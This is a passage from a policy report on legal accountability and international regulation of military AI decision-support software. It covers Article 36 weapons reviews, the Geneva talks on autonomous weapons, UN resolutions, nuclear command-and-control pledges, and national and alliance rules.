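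According to Just Security, dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, is a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They would not need to prove that the person intended to hit a school. But Article 92 does not apply to civilian officials. Prosecutors would also have to connect the failure to a particular person, which could be difficult because the mistakes in Minab reportedly went back years and involved several layers of staff.

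The United States must investigate credible allegations of serious violations even if nobody is ever charged. Just Security says the law also requires the investigation to be independent and public. The customary rule it cites requires states to investigate war crimes and prosecute where appropriate, but does not clearly require them to publish the findings. The Pentagon's decision to withhold its Minab report is therefore easier to criticise as a failure of accountability than as a separate legal violation.

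### Whether advisory software needs a legal review

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States conduct these reviews themselves. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but reviews weapons under its own policy.

Autonomous weapons clearly need a legal review, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether AI decision-support systems do. They report that the ICRC wants reviews of advisory software built into a weapon platform, which it regards as part of a "means" of warfare, and of software that influences how forces use weapons, which it regards as part of a "method" of warfare. On that view, Maven and the Gospel would probably both need a review.

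One argument against requiring legal review of software that sorts intelligence is that it is closer to a map or a radio than to a weapon. Weather forecasts also influence how aircraft attack, and few people would want lawyers to review every forecasting program. A workable compromise might be to review software that nominates people or places for attack, or that estimates how many civilians a strike would kill. Blanchard and Bruun note that states have not yet addressed the question systematically.

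A review could be useful even if it did not lead to a ban. Lawyers could ask for error rates in cities, check whether the display shows how old each source is, and approve the software only for certain uses. They would also need to decide which later changes require a new review. If they had approved Lavender at one minimum score, for example, their findings might not hold on the days when officers reportedly lowered it.

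A review of the software could show that users were able to approve a strike based on an expired record without checking it, though it would not reveal that one building in the database had become a school.

### What carries over from the debate on autonomous weapons

Blanchard and Bruun wrote their comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), mainly to help governments decide whether the existing talks on autonomous weapons should cover advisory systems.

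The central legal principle that people remain responsible for an attack and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine applies to both kinds of system. Several practical measures also apply to both, including clear chains of command, audit trails and procedures for investigating harm. Both can make it hard to establish who caused an error, because developers, data specialists, analysts and commanders all contribute to the result. Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands problem".

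The user of an autonomous weapon judges whether an attack is lawful before activating it, while a person using advisory software makes that judgment after seeing the output. The earlier judgment can become outdated as civilians move around, so common safeguards limit the weapon's targets, area and operating time, or let someone switch it off. Limiting the area of operation does little to help an analyst who believes a false label from advisory software.

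Another question in the comparison is whether relying on probabilities weakens duties that depend on the facts of each attack. A score of 90 might summarise how closely a man resembles known militants, but the law requires a judgement about whether that particular man is a lawful target. In her Lieber Institute article, Greipl argues that lawyers tend to imagine a rational decision-maker who controls the tools. She warns that users are unlikely to notice a mistake if the software's assumptions match theirs. She doubts that minimum review times will be enough, and wants scrutiny to begin when an armed force decides which system to buy.

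Advisory systems also raise issues outside targeting law. Collecting phone data on a whole population affects human rights even if no strike follows, but this has received little attention in talks on autonomous weapons.

Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for governments:

| Option | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Add advisory systems to the talks on autonomous weapons | Uses a decade of expertise on human control | Those talks do not focus on AI, and would have to cover either very few advisory systems or too many to discuss in detail |
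| Create a separate process | Leaves room for data, surveillance and lessons from civilian AI | Takes time and money, and could produce conflicting rules for equipment that switches between modes |
| Take no specific approach | Is flexible and covers many military uses of AI | Tends to produce general statements with few detailed safeguards |

They consider all three defensible and leave the choice to politics, but they recommend that states consider a dedicated process. Equipment such as Patriot could be subject to conflicting rules.

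There is also a middle case, in which people approve whatever the software suggests. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an advisory system can then become an autonomous weapon in practice. A treaty limited to weapons that attack "without human intervention" would give governments a reason to keep an approval button, even if the person pressing it knows very little.

### The talks in Geneva

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on possible elements of an instrument, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian news report. The group did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding.

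Campaigners wanted the parties to go further at their review conference in November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. On 21 November, the parties instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that a binding treaty is "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and cited a recent General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations.

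Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

A binding protocol might still leave out most advisory software. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the talks as covering weapons that select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. Prompt Media warns against confusing the Gospel and Lavender with such weapons. The reported failures in Gaza and Minab involved human approval, so they would probably fall outside the protocol.

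### UN resolutions on military AI

The General Assembly has a separate process that can cover advisory systems. In 2024 its disarmament committee asked the secretary-general to collect states' views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. The vote was 165 to 2 (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*).

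In 2025, the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a follow-up to the 2024 UN resolution on military AI (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The General Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5 (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but opposed this one, arguing that it risked leading to global governance of military AI (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

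The resolution led to three days of informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the meeting the first such gathering under UN auspices and lists military targeting among its subjects. The meeting had no mandate to write rules, but the resolution requires the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs to give the Assembly's disarmament committee a factual summary of the discussions.

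The subject of this process fits the problems in Gaza and Minab better, and no single state can veto an Assembly resolution. But such resolutions are generally not binding, and the United States, Israel and Russia voted against the latest one. A detailed text could still help other countries write their own rules or decide what to require from suppliers.

### Human control of nuclear decisions

In December 2025 the General Assembly also adopted a Mexican proposal demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

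A government can vote against the resolution and still oppose letting software launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political commitments, which later leaders could abandon without breaking a treaty.

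The 2022 pledge includes the word "informing", so it covers the information that leaders receive as well as their final decision. A president who orders retaliation after a false alarm from an AI warning system would still keep a pledge that covered only the final decision. Neither commitment requires a second, independent sensor or a minimum time to check a warning.

On 4 December 2026, the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and mentioned the risks of AI in early-warning systems. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an AP report, notes that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

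### Declarations, alliance principles and national rules

Outside the UN, governments have produced several texts that cover advisory systems more directly:

| Text | Legal force | Relevance to advisory software |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, led by the United States, 2023 | Voluntary | Covers decision support and asks states to train users against automation bias |
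| Blueprint for Action from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in Seoul, 2024 | Voluntary | Applies to military AI generally and keeps responsibility with people |
| NATO's principles of responsible use, 2021 | A political commitment by allies | Include reliability, and the ability to explain and trace outputs |
| British Ministry of Defence directive JSP 936, 2024 | Mandatory inside the ministry, but not legislation | Applies to defence AI generally, including software that is not a weapon |
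| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding law | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

The voluntary texts cover more than the weapons talks, partly because governments risk less by endorsing them. Support for them may be weakening. At the third REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

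NATO's principles matter in practice because the alliance bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. Traceability, one of those principles, could mean that an officer can trace a target nomination to its original image and date, which would give the officer a better chance of noticing an old record. It could also mean only that the supplier keeps technical logs the officer never sees. Allies would need to write the first, more useful meaning into contracts and training.

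British officials must follow Britain's directive, which covers much of the software that Directive 3000.09 omits. Britain has also joined Additional Protocol I, so it must review new weapons under the treaty as well as under its own policy. Britain would still have to decide whether a particular advisory program counts as a means or method of warfare.

The EU AI Act's military exemption depends on how a system is used. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force, the Act can apply to the police force's use while the army's use remains exempt. The army must still follow the law of war, but the Act does not require it to document, test or supervise the software as a police force might have to.
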